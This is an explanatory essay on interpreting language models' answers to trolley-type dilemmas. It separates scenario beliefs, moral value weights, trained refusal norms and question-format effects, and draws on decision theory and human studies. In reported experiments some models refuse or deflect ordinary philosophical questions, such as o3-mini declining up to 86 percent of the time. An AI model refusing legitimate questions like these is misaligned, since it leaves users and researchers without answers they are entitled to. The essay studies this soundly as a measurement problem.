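# Beliefs, values and refusal norms in language model answers to hypothetical dilemmas

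## What goes into an answer to a hypothetical dilemma

A hypothetical dilemma is a short invented case in which every option carries a serious harm. Philosophers use such cases to test moral principles, and psychologists use them to study how people make judgments. More recently, researchers have given them to large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what values the models have acquired. Many of the cases are versions of the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop the trolley and save the five by pushing a large man off a bridge above the track, which will kill him.

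If a model says "do not push", the answer could come from a moral judgment, a doubt about the physics, a trained rule about what to say, or the way the researcher asked.

### Four readings of "do not push"

The model may assign a low probability to the push working. "Pushing him will stop the trolley" is a stipulation, a fact that the respondent has to take as given. The respondent's scenario belief is what it takes to be true or likely inside the story. This belief can differ from the stipulation, since a human body hardly looks heavy enough to stop a trolley. A respondent that thinks the five will probably die anyway has little reason to push, even if it cares only about the number of deaths.

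Or the model may accept that pushing the man would stop the trolley, but give great weight to not using a person as a means. A value weight is how much an outcome or a kind of act counts for or against an option, given what the respondent believes. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect of diverting it. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models. GPT-5.5 approved of pulling the lever partly because it does not use the lone worker as a means in the direct way that some other trolley cases do.

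A third possibility is that developers trained the model not to endorse killing, whatever the story. This would be a refusal norm, a trained rule about which questions to answer, decline or answer neutrally, largely independent of what happens in the scenario. A model following such a rule may apologize and decline to answer, or may answer "no" when the prompt allows only "yes" or "no".

Finally, the question format may have produced the answer. A forced choice accepts only the listed substantive options, so the answer can reflect habits unrelated to the dilemma, such as favoring the first option.

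An experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows several of these influences. Himmelreich put the footbridge case to four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 in four wordings, 100 times each. Two wordings only named the dilemma and asked "should I" push, and they differed in the order of the options. The third described the case in full, including that the man's body will stop the trolley. The fourth asked whether pushing is morally permissible. The table's cells give the percentages of yes answers, no answers and refusals.

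| Model | "Should I", yes listed first | "Should I", no listed first | Case described in full | "Is it permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

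GPT-4o-mini appears firmly opposed to pushing until it is asked whether pushing is permissible. Part of the change could come from a real difference in meaning, because a person can think an act is permissible and still not advise it. But Himmelreich also tried a version of the lever case in which "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, and GPT-4o-mini answered yes 91 percent of the time. When "yes" meant pulling the lever, it answered yes 88 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the wording. These answers seem to reflect a tendency to say "yes" much more than a view about whether to pull the lever.

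When the prompt described the case in full, o3-mini's refusals fell from 86 percent to none, although the outcomes in the story stayed the same. A refusal norm would produce this pattern. But the full description also made the stipulation explicit, so scenario belief may partly explain the rise in "yes" answers from 2 to 71 percent. Reversing the order of the options cut o3's refusals by 27 points and raised its "no" answers by 26, which suggests that some of those "no" answers are refusals in another form.

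GPT-4o gave the most consistent answers of the four models, but its answers are the hardest to interpret. It rejected pushing under every wording, yet it endorsed pulling the lever 99 to 100 percent of the time when the prompt described that case or asked about permissibility. A blanket rule against endorsing killing would have blocked both. The pattern could reflect a heavy weight against using a person as a means, doubt that a body can stop a trolley, or a narrower trained rule about pushing people to their deaths. The choices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because different combinations of beliefs and value weights can produce the same choices.

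The difference matters for predicting what the model will do. If it answers as it does because it thinks the intervention is unlikely to succeed, good evidence that the intervention works should change the answer. If it gives weight to not using people, that evidence will have little effect, but the model may approve a plan in which the death is a side effect. An answer produced by a refusal norm is little help in predicting what the model would do as an agent operating real equipment, where nobody asks it about killing. An answer that depends on the format may change when the question is reworded.

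The reason behind an answer also affects how to correct it. A developer who dislikes "do not push" might need to supply better facts, change the model's priorities, narrow a refusal rule, or just write a better questionnaire. The wrong fix could do harm. If the model has a mistaken belief about momentum, for example, rewarding it for answering "push" may teach it that using people as brakes is acceptable.

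### How a chat model comes to answer

As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. It acquires this ability in pretraining, when developers repeatedly feed it the beginning of a passage and adjust its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The passages come from a large part of the internet and almost certainly include a great deal of writing about trolley problems. Madur warns that when models agree on the classic cases, they may be reproducing the textbook answer.

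Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In the most common method, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Often a second model learns to predict the ratings and does some of the rating itself. The same kind of rating can instill both a refusal norm ("decline questions like this one") and a value weight ("prefer answers that avoid harm"), which is one reason the two are hard to tell apart afterward.

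To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token; at 1, the default for OpenAI's models, it samples from the unadjusted probabilities. A single answer to a dilemma is therefore one sample, and researchers estimate the answer probability by asking many times. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever. It answered yes 30 percent of the time and no 21 percent, and otherwise declined or did not commit itself. Nine days later, with the same prompt and model version, it answered yes in 14 of 100 trials. He suspects that the software around the model had changed. If so, an answer probability depends on the deployed system and the date as well as on the model.

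Many current models also write a passage of reasoning before they answer, and the software samples that passage too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate reasoning passages about the same case, then asked for a probability several times from each passage. About half of the variation within a case came from which passage the model had written. The effect may be smaller for moral verdicts. Madur found that turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, depending on the model.

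Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation with a language model starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A researcher can therefore ask for a choice in one conversation and a probability in another without either answer influencing the other. This makes models easier to study than people, who remember what they have just said and may try to stay consistent with it.

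### What "belief" and "value" can mean for a model

None of this requires a view on whether models have experiences. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a dispositional account on which believing something resembles having a personality trait. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do, whatever goes on in the brain underneath. Schwitzgebel's own account of human belief includes dispositions to conscious experience. For machines he proposes a reduced notion, "belief*", which leaves those out. A model believes* a proposition, roughly, if it

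- affirms the proposition consistently when someone asks about it directly;
- often brings it in when it bears on another question;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance of it;
- draws its obvious consequences where they matter;
- keeps doing all this until contrary evidence arrives.

In early 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models failed this standard on many subjects. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named both iron and cobalt, in a single reply, as the element two places to the right of manganese. Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases in kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers tested whether one number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had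 held back. That number ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weak ones. All the questions depended on matters of fact, so the result applies to moral dilemmas only by analogy.

Herrmann and Levinstein are more skeptical of behavior as evidence, partly because a model cannot collect on a bet. They look inside the model for a representation of truth and set four criteria, each a matter of degree:

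- **Accuracy**: the representation marks mostly true claims as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence**: it respects logic and paraphrase. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use**: the model relies on the representation to produce its output, so that altering it changes what the model writes.

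The criteria help researchers avoid measuring the wrong thing. One early method of reading truth from a model's internal activity scored above 80 percent on common facts, then fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since applied all four criteria and found strong accuracy and reliable use in large models, with moderate coherence. Their results also held across subjects when they trained their measuring tool on diverse data.

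A model's beliefs about a thought experiment can hardly be checked for accuracy, because the events are invented. It matters more whether those beliefs are consistent with each other and whether the model uses them to choose. If a model gives a 95 percent chance that pushing a man off a bridge will stop a trolley from killing five people, it should also expect those five to be alive when asked who survives the push. Its choice should be open to change if that probability drops.

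Values allow the same treatment. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out the dispositional account for desire alongside belief and notes that a popular version of it makes no appeal to conscious experience. A value weight is then a tendency to choose, across many cases, as if some feature counted for so much. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, turned this into arithmetic. Their models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and they fitted

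logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

where *p* is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's advantage on attribute *f*, and β_f is the weight the choices imply for that attribute. The fitted weights predicted 80 percent of new choices. Yet the attribute that a model named as most important matched the one that the weights picked out only 61 percent of the time, so a model's account of its own values is a poor substitute for the pattern in its choices. The pattern has its own weakness. As Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out, any behavior at all fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences.

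Older work often ran the two notions together. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, surveyed 28 models on 1,367 short moral scenarios. For each action they defined an "action likelihood", the total probability of all replies that amount to choosing it:

p(action | scenario) = Σ p(reply | scenario), summed over the replies that express that action.

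They averaged this over six forms of the question and called the result a moral belief, using "preference" for much the same thing. "Preference" is the better word because the result is a revealed preference, a priority inferred from choices in particular cases. Nobody asked the models what they expected to happen in the scenario.

Averaging across question forms addressed the effect of format. As Shi and Scherrer (2024) explain in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a model that always picks the first option will look certain within one form of the question and inconsistent across forms. The researchers paid less attention to refusal norms. When a model declined to answer, they told it not to say that a language model cannot answer moral questions, and they left invalid answers out of the calculation. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, and four leading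 commercial models all strongly favored the option "I refuse to assist in suicide". That preference could be a judgment about the mother's case or a trained response to the topic of suicide, and the survey could not distinguish between the two.

### Is a refusal norm a value?

One could object that the contrast is artificial, because someone decided, presumably for moral reasons, that the model should not endorse killing, and a model that declines is acting on that decision. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark that tests models against ranked lists of moral rules, takes this view and scores a refusal as the scenario's default outcome, because inaction also has foreseeable consequences. In the footbridge case, the trolley kills the five by default, so a refusal and "do not push" lead to the same result. This scoring is reasonable for judging what a system would bring about, but it discards the information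 needed to explain why the system would do so.

Himmelreich holds that refusals are not evidence of a model's moral stance. He observes that GPT-4o often apologized and then discussed the lever case at length, and that its refusal rate on an identical prompt changed within days. Neither point quite answers the objection. Someone who thinks it wrong to give advice about killing might also discuss the case at length, and a rule that a company enforces through a filter outside the model still shapes how the deployed system behaves. On the dispositional view, a stable tendency to decline can count as a value as much as any other stable tendency can.

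Value weights and refusal norms can be distinguished by what changes an answer. Value weights make the answer depend on what happens in the scenario, such as how many people die, how likely the rescue is, whether the man agreed to be pushed, and whether his death is the means or a side effect, while refusal norms make it depend on the topic, the asker and the format. If a model stops answering "do not push" when the five people at risk become five million, the change comes from a value weight. If it does so when "should I" becomes "is it permissible" and the deaths stay the same, a refusal norm or the format is the more likely cause.

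An absolute prohibition on killing is a borderline case. It doesn't depend on how many lives are at stake, but it does depend on the kind of act in the story, so it counts as a value with a very large weight. If the model gives the same answer when the man chooses to jump, the prohibition looks more like a reaction to the topic. Killing is both an event in the story and a topic of the conversation, so an edit that removes the event also removes the topic.

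Concern for the asker is even harder to classify. "Should I push him?" could conceivably come from someone standing on a bridge. In data that Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl collected for a 2025 study and Himmelreich reexamined, the older model o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis 28 times and pointed the user to mental health services. It never did so for the lever question. A model that declines for this reason is weighing an outcome outside the story. Such an answer counts as a refusal norm in a study of how the model would treat the man on the bridge, but it would count as a value in a study of how the model treats its users.

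## Why a choice alone does not reveal a value

Suppose a researcher gives a model the footbridge case in 100 new conversations, and the answer is "push" in 20 of them. The researcher can use a simple formula to work out what kinds of respondent would produce this result.

Let *p* be the chance that the respondent gives to the push stopping the trolley, and *N* the number of people on the track. On average, pushing saves *pN* lives and costs one. Let *k* be the extra weight against using a person as a means, counted in lives, so that *k* = 3 makes using the man as bad as three further deaths. The net case for pushing is then

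S = pN − 1 − k

A perfectly steady respondent would push whenever S is above zero. Models give different answers to the same prompt, so a better fit is the logit rule, which economists use for noisy choices. It puts the push rate at 50 percent when S is zero and moves it smoothly toward 0 or 100 percent as S falls or rises. Finally, let *r* be the chance that a trained "no" replaces the answer, whatever the story contains:

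push rate = (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−S))

### Three respondents with the same push rate

| Respondent | p | k | r | Push rate at N = 5 | Push rate at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objector | 1 | 5.39 | 0 | 20% | 97% |
| Doubter | 0.4 | 2.39 | 0 | 20% | 65% |
| Rule-follower | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 20% | 40% |

The objector is sure that the push will save all five people but has a strong aversion to using people, so its S is 5 − 1 − 5.39 = −1.39, which gives a push rate of 20 percent. The doubter's aversion is less than half as strong, but it expects the push to save only two of the five, so its S is also −1.39. The rule-follower is evenly split between pushing and not pushing, but a trained "no" overrides its judgment 60 percent of the time. It pushes in half of the remaining cases, so its push rate is also 20 percent.

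A quantity is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the data. Here we have one push rate and three unknowns, so none of the unknowns is identified. Asking the question another thousand times would make the 20 percent estimate more precise, but it would not rule out any of the three respondents.

Doubling the number of people on the track seems to distinguish the respondents, provided that the noise in each one's choices is the same size when counted in lives, as the formula implicitly assumes. Five more lives add 5 to the objector's S but only 2 to the doubter's, and the rule-follower can never push more than 40 percent of the time.

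### What changing the numbers can settle

There is no good reason to expect that. For a one-word answer, halving the temperature setting makes the choice twice as sharp, although the model's beliefs and values have not changed. Let *b* stand for this sharpness:

push rate = (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−b(pN − 1 − k)))

Each extra person on the track now adds *bp* to the exponent, while the fixed part is *b*(1 + *k*). Varying *N* lets us estimate only these two products, not *b*, *p* and *k* separately. A respondent with *p* = 1, *k* = 5.39 and *b* = 1 pushes at the same rate at every *N* as one with *p* = 0.4, *k* = 1.56 and *b* = 2.5. So does a respondent with *k* = 0 and *b* = 6.39, which has no objection to using people but gives the push a 16 percent chance of working.

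The three share a switch point, the number of people at which S is zero. It equals (1 + *k*)/*p*, or 6.39. Varying *N* identifies this ratio but not *p* and *k* separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) face the same limit in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where they fit weights to models' medical decisions and report only the weight of one kind of error relative to another.

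The trained "no" is easier to detect. As *N* grows, S eventually outweighs everything else and the push rate levels off at 1 − *r*, so a rate that stays at 40 percent as people are added to the track points to an *r* of 0.6. The test has to include large values of *N*, because the rule-follower's rates of 20 percent at five people and 40 percent at ten also fit a respondent with no trained "no" and a low sensitivity to numbers. At 30 people, that respondent would push 97 percent of the time, while the rule-follower would still push 40 percent of the time.

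Even a clear ceiling has other possible causes. The formula gives the thirtieth life the same weight as the first. If the respondent values each extra life less than the one before, its push rate can level off because of its values. An absolute prohibition on using people gives a push rate of zero at every *N*, and so does a rule of always answering "no".

Training can also bias the answer without replacing it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trades expected utility against departing from a default policy, and connects this form with common methods of training language models. Suppose that the default is to say "push" one time in five. With *b* = 1, this subtracts 1.39 from S, whatever the number of people on the track. A respondent with this default and a *k* of 4 then behaves exactly like the objector, whose *k* is 5.39.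 So although the ceiling can reveal a rule that overrides the case, the answers don't distinguish a trained leaning toward "no" from a scruple.

One could also vary the number of people on the bridge. If pushing kills *M* people, S becomes *pN* − *M* − *k*. Each extra person on the track adds *bp* to the exponent and each extra person on the bridge subtracts *b*, so dividing the first effect by the size of the second gives *p*. If it takes 2.5 more people on the track to offset one more on the bridge, *p* is 0.4.

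This works only if all lives count equally and the respondent is certain that the people it pushes will die. A respondent that is sure the push will work, but gives one bystander's life the same weight as the lives of 2.5 people already in danger, would make the same choices. The objection to using people must also have a fixed weight, however many people the respondent uses. If it applies to each person, the total weight against pushing becomes *M*(1 + *k*), and the ratio is again (1 + *k*)/*p*.

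### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists have faced this problem for about a century, because they wanted to measure probability and value together from choices. Frank Ramsey proposed a method in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. It starts from a proposition that matters to a person only through what depends on it, such as that a coin will land heads. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral. Suppose that she prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the book or the other way around. She then gives heads a probability of one half. An observer can use her choices between bets on the coin to measure how much she values other things, and can then work out her probabilities for other events from her bets on them. Elliott later tried to do without ethically neutral propositions in *Ramsey without Ethical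 Neutrality*.

Whether a trolley stops before it kills five people is about as far from ethically neutral as a proposition can be.

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the standard joint derivation of probabilities and utilities from choices. An act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Pushing the man, for instance, leads to one death if his body stops the trolley and six if it doesn't. Savage listed conditions that a consistent person's choices among acts should meet, and proved that a person whose choices meet them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability for each event.

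Savage gives the example of a person about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. He offers the person a dollar for picking an egg that turns out to be good. If the person picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that the person thinks it more likely to be good. He also promises to replace both eggs with good ones either way. This leaves the person with no stake in the eggs apart from the dollar, whereas nobody can make such a promise about the five people on the track.

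In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the mathematics by letting the outcomes be lotteries with known odds, such as bets on a roulette wheel. The known odds make it possible to measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another if a given state occurs, but not how much outcomes in that state matter compared with outcomes in a different one.

Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, with an example that Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops in four versions. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer tries to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In one version he thinks the chances are even but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A dollar won if she survives is worth twice as much to him as a dollar won if she dies, so he bets as if her chance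 of survival were two in three. In another version nothing would matter to him if she died, so he bets as if she were certain to survive. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and the observer sees no inconsistency that would show the inferred belief is wrong.

The name for this is state-dependent utility: how much an outcome is worth depends on which state occurs. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general result. Take any probabilities μ(*s*) and utilities u(*s*) that fit a person's choices, and replace the probabilities with any others, μ′(*s*), that rule out none of the same states. The choices still fit if the utilities become

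u′(s) = (μ(s) / μ′(s)) · u(s)

because the product of probability and utility stays the same in every state.

For example, the doubter on the footbridge gives the push a 40 percent chance of working. We can raise that to 80 percent and count everything half as much if the push works and three times as much if it fails. Each person on the track still contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a life to S, and the pushed man's death still counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the choices are the same for any number of people on the track or the bridge. The new values aren't absurd, since a death that saves nobody may well seem worse than one that saves five.

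Savage could reply that this description of the consequences leaves out too much. He considers someone who would rather own a bathing suit than a tennis racket, but would prefer the racket on learning that a picnic won't be near water. In his view, the real consequences are a swim with friends or sitting on the beach with a useless racket, and the person's ranking of those doesn't depend on where the picnic is. Similarly, "the man dies saving five" and "the man dies in vain" could be separate consequences.

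But Savage's method also needs constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. One such act would have to result in "the man dies saving five" even if the trolley doesn't stop. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities to an unstated assumption that each constant act is equally valuable in every state. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* drops that assumption within Savage's framework, and the probabilities are no longer unique.

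Savage conceded the point to Aumann: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". That is reasonable for small bets on the weather, because rain hardly changes the value of a dollar. But in a moral dilemma, the respondent cares precisely about what happens in each state.

### When the respondent may not be rational

So far we have assumed that the respondent pursues its values sensibly, apart from some noise and perhaps a trained refusal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the agent's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because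 a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behavior.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and they find that some useless explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent values nothing and acts by reflex. In another, it values doing exactly what it does in each situation, for its own sake. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation also makes the program barely longer, and produces an agent that wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always picks the worst means of getting it.

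All three have counterparts in the footbridge case. The reflex is a trained "no" with *r* = 1. The agent that values its own behavior is a respondent with a separate *k* for every wording of every case, chosen to match its answers. The reversed agent is the result of flipping the signs of S and *b*. The formula then gives the same push rates for a respondent that wants as many deaths as possible and reliably acts against its own wishes. More scenarios won't necessarily help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

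The simplicity result has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are complex also rests on an informal argument about how intricate human biases are. Still, Armstrong and Mindermann are right that inferring values from behavior requires some assumption about how the agent turns values into actions. They call these normative assumptions and think that people share many of them, which lets people agree about what others want. Common sense rules out the model that secretly wants more deaths, but it helps much less in choosing between the objector and the doubter, since both are ordinary.

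### Ways to separate belief from value

To infer a value from a choice, researchers can add assumptions and defend them. They might assume that a death counts the same whether or not the push works, or that the weights in a model's utility function stay fixed across similar cases. Yamin and colleagues make the second kind of assumption in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to rule out a utility function that simply rewards whatever the model did in each context.

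The result can depend heavily on such an assumption. In a 2023 draft of his paper, Tsakas considers a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the implied chance is 82 percent, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50 percent.

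One can also ask the respondent for *p* directly. If the switch point is 6.39 and the respondent reports a 40 percent chance that the push will work, *k* is 0.4 × 6.39 − 1, or about 1.56. Economists already combine reports and choices. Tsakas cites 2008 work by Delavande that estimated how women valued the possible outcomes of birth control, using the methods they chose and the chances of pregnancy they reported.

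Savage doubted that what people say under direct questioning has much to do with how they act under uncertainty, and he wanted any real difference in belief to show up in behavior other than talk. He was more favorable to asking people what they would do in a described situation, which he saw as a compromise between economy and rigor. A hypothetical dilemma is a question of that kind. His worry about direct questions applies to models too, since a model's reported probability is one more piece of text. An error in the reported probability also causes an error in the estimated value. For example, if the respondent reports 80 percent but chooses as if the chance were 40, the estimate of *k* rises from 1.56 to 4.11.

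A researcher can also change the facts and observe the choices. No variation in *N* could separate the three respondents, but convincing each of them that the push is certain to work separates the objector from the other two. With five people on the track, the objector still pushes 20 percent of the time, while the respondents that had put the chance of success at 40 percent and 16 percent now each push more than 99 percent of the time.

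Decision theorists have proposed something close to this, asking people to choose as if given probabilities were true. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in a similar way. Economists tend to find hypothetical choices awkward, but a study of thought experiments already uses them. The method depends on the respondent adopting the stated probability. If the respondent at 40 percent moves only to 60 percent when told that the push is certain to work, its switch point falls to 4.26. A researcher who assumes that it fully believed the stated probability will then put *k* at 3.26 instead of 1.56, and mistake the remaining doubt for a moral scruple.

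To avoid the respondent's stake in the outcome, Tsakas suggests asking about a related fact that the respondent has no reason to care about. In his example, the paralyzed man has a 50 percent chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once she knows the outcome, she doesn't care which one he took. If her bets on whether he took the drug are settled only if he recovers, they therefore show how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug, given that he recovered. Bets settled only if he stays paralyzed show how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug, given that he didn't recover.

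Suppose that these two probabilities are 2/3 and 2/5. His overall chance of recovery must then be 37.5 percent, since only that weighting makes them average to the known 50 percent (0.375 × 2/3 + 0.625 × 2/5 = 0.5). By Bayes' rule, his chance of recovery is 25 percent on the placebo and 50 percent on the drug.

In the footbridge dilemma, the related fact could be whether the trolley was empty or full of coal, with even odds. A loaded trolley is harder to stop, but the coal should not matter to the respondent once it knows who lived and who died. The method still requires the respondent to have a stake in the bets, and a model has none. In practice, its answers about the coal would also be reports of its beliefs, though they would be less affected by what it thinks of pushing people off bridges.

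## How human respondents replace the facts a scenario states

In seven studies with 968 participants, reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) found that people relied on their own estimates of how likely a result was, even when told explicitly that an action would have a particular result. These estimates influenced their moral judgments. The finding contradicts the usual assumption of psychologists who give people trolley cases, which is that respondents accept the outcomes as stated. If they did, and they approved of killing one to save five in one case but rejected it in another, the difference would have to come from their values.

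Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that a feature such as the intention to harm may change people's verdicts partly by changing what they expect to happen. Two cases meant to differ only in a morally relevant way may also differ in how likely the rescue seems.

### How much certainty people accept

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, measured these estimates with two dilemmas modeled on the lever and footbridge cases. In the car dilemma, the respondent is driving a truck toward five people in a car stopped next to a cliff, and can swerve into a bystander instead. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the respondent pushes an innocent companion off a cliff. In the first experiment, 112 people recruited online each read one dilemma and chose the morally better option. They then estimated four probabilities: that the five would survive and that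 the one would die if they killed, and that the five would die and that the one would survive if they didn't. In the car dilemma, 82 percent judged killing the better option, compared with 47 percent in the hostage dilemma.

The descriptions in that experiment mentioned only the deaths, which may be why people doubted that the others would survive. In a second experiment with 401 people, Shou and Song also stated who would not die, but the average estimates still stayed well below 100 percent. Their regression implies that respondents gave the five about a 74 percent chance of surviving if the driver swerved, but only about 40 percent if the respondent pushed the companion. Such doubt is fairly reasonable, since a gangster who murders hostages may also break his word. After the researchers accounted for all four estimates, the difference in verdicts between the two dilemmas was no longer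 statistically significant, although it had been in the first experiment.

In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) extended the method to 18 standard dilemmas, with 84 people answering each one. The dilemmas said what "will" happen, yet only 14 percent of the estimates put the five's chance of survival at 100 percent if the respondent killed. People believed the bad outcome more readily, and in 38 percent of the estimates they rated the death of the one as certain.

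The table shows the average estimates, in percent, for the six dilemmas in which respondents thought the one person had more than a 75 percent chance of surviving if they did nothing. In Transplant, for example, the five need organs that the one could supply.

| Dilemma | Five survive if I kill | One dies if I kill | One survives if I don't | Five die if I don't | Expected lives gained by killing | Chose killing |
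|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 84 | 80 | 78 | 77 | 2.5 | 55 |
| Fumes | 82 | 85 | 80 | 78 | 2.4 | 54 |
| Shipyard | 82 | 71 | 80 | 76 | 2.4 | 83 |
| Car | 82 | 82 | 86 | 75 | 2.2 | 61 |
| Transplant | 70 | 90 | 84 | 75 | 1.5 | 23 |
| Footbridge | 69 | 86 | 87 | 75 | 1.4 | 24 |

If the five live or die together, the expected gain can be calculated from the four estimates. By the respondents' estimates for the footbridge, pushing raises the five's chance of surviving from about 25 to 69 percent, an expected gain of 2.15 lives. It also raises the man's chance of dying from 13 to 86 percent, an expected loss of 0.73 lives, so the net gain is about 1.4 lives. In the stories as written, the gain is four lives. The formula S = *pN* − 1 − *k* accounts only for doubt about whether the push will work, but the respondents also doubted that the five would die without it.

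The estimates partly explain why people will pull a lever but not push a man. They don't explain it fully, because killing still saves lives on average in every row, and because people judge Switch and Shipyard very differently even though the estimated gain is almost the same. After Shou and colleagues adjusted for the four estimates, the odds of choosing to kill across all 18 dilemmas were still about three and a half times as high in the cases without personal force as in those with it.

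The hostage dilemma may be an exception. When sign errors in Shou and Song's printed formula are corrected, the average estimates in their second experiment imply that killing gains about two lives in the car dilemma but only 0.1 in the hostage dilemma, where a respondent who cared only about the number of deaths would have had almost no reason to kill. Shou and Song report that killing had the higher expected value by almost every respondent's own estimates, even among those who rejected it. But their printed formula favors killing, because in places it subtracts the chance that people survive instead of adding it.

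### Julie and Mark

A similar doubt arises in the debate about moral dumbfounding. In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told 31 students about a brother and sister who have sex once while on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Only 20 percent of the students thought this was OK. An interviewer then argued against the students' reasons, reminding them that nobody had come to harm, but the figure rose only to 32 percent. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. Haidt took this dumbfounding, in which people stubbornly keep a moral judgment they can't support with reasons, as evidence that such judgments come from feelings like disgust and that people look for reasons afterward.

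The argument works only if the students believed that the sex was harmless. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 other students to rate how believable they found four parts of the story, from 0 to 100. They readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (average 83), but not that the siblings would never do it again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one part at 40 or lower.

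Royzman and colleagues then repeated Haidt's interview with 28 students and asked at the end what they believed. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the counterargument, which ended with the assurance that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and none of them changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standard they were dumbfounded, yet none of the 21 believed that the act would be free of bad consequences. The counterargument had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those asked explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

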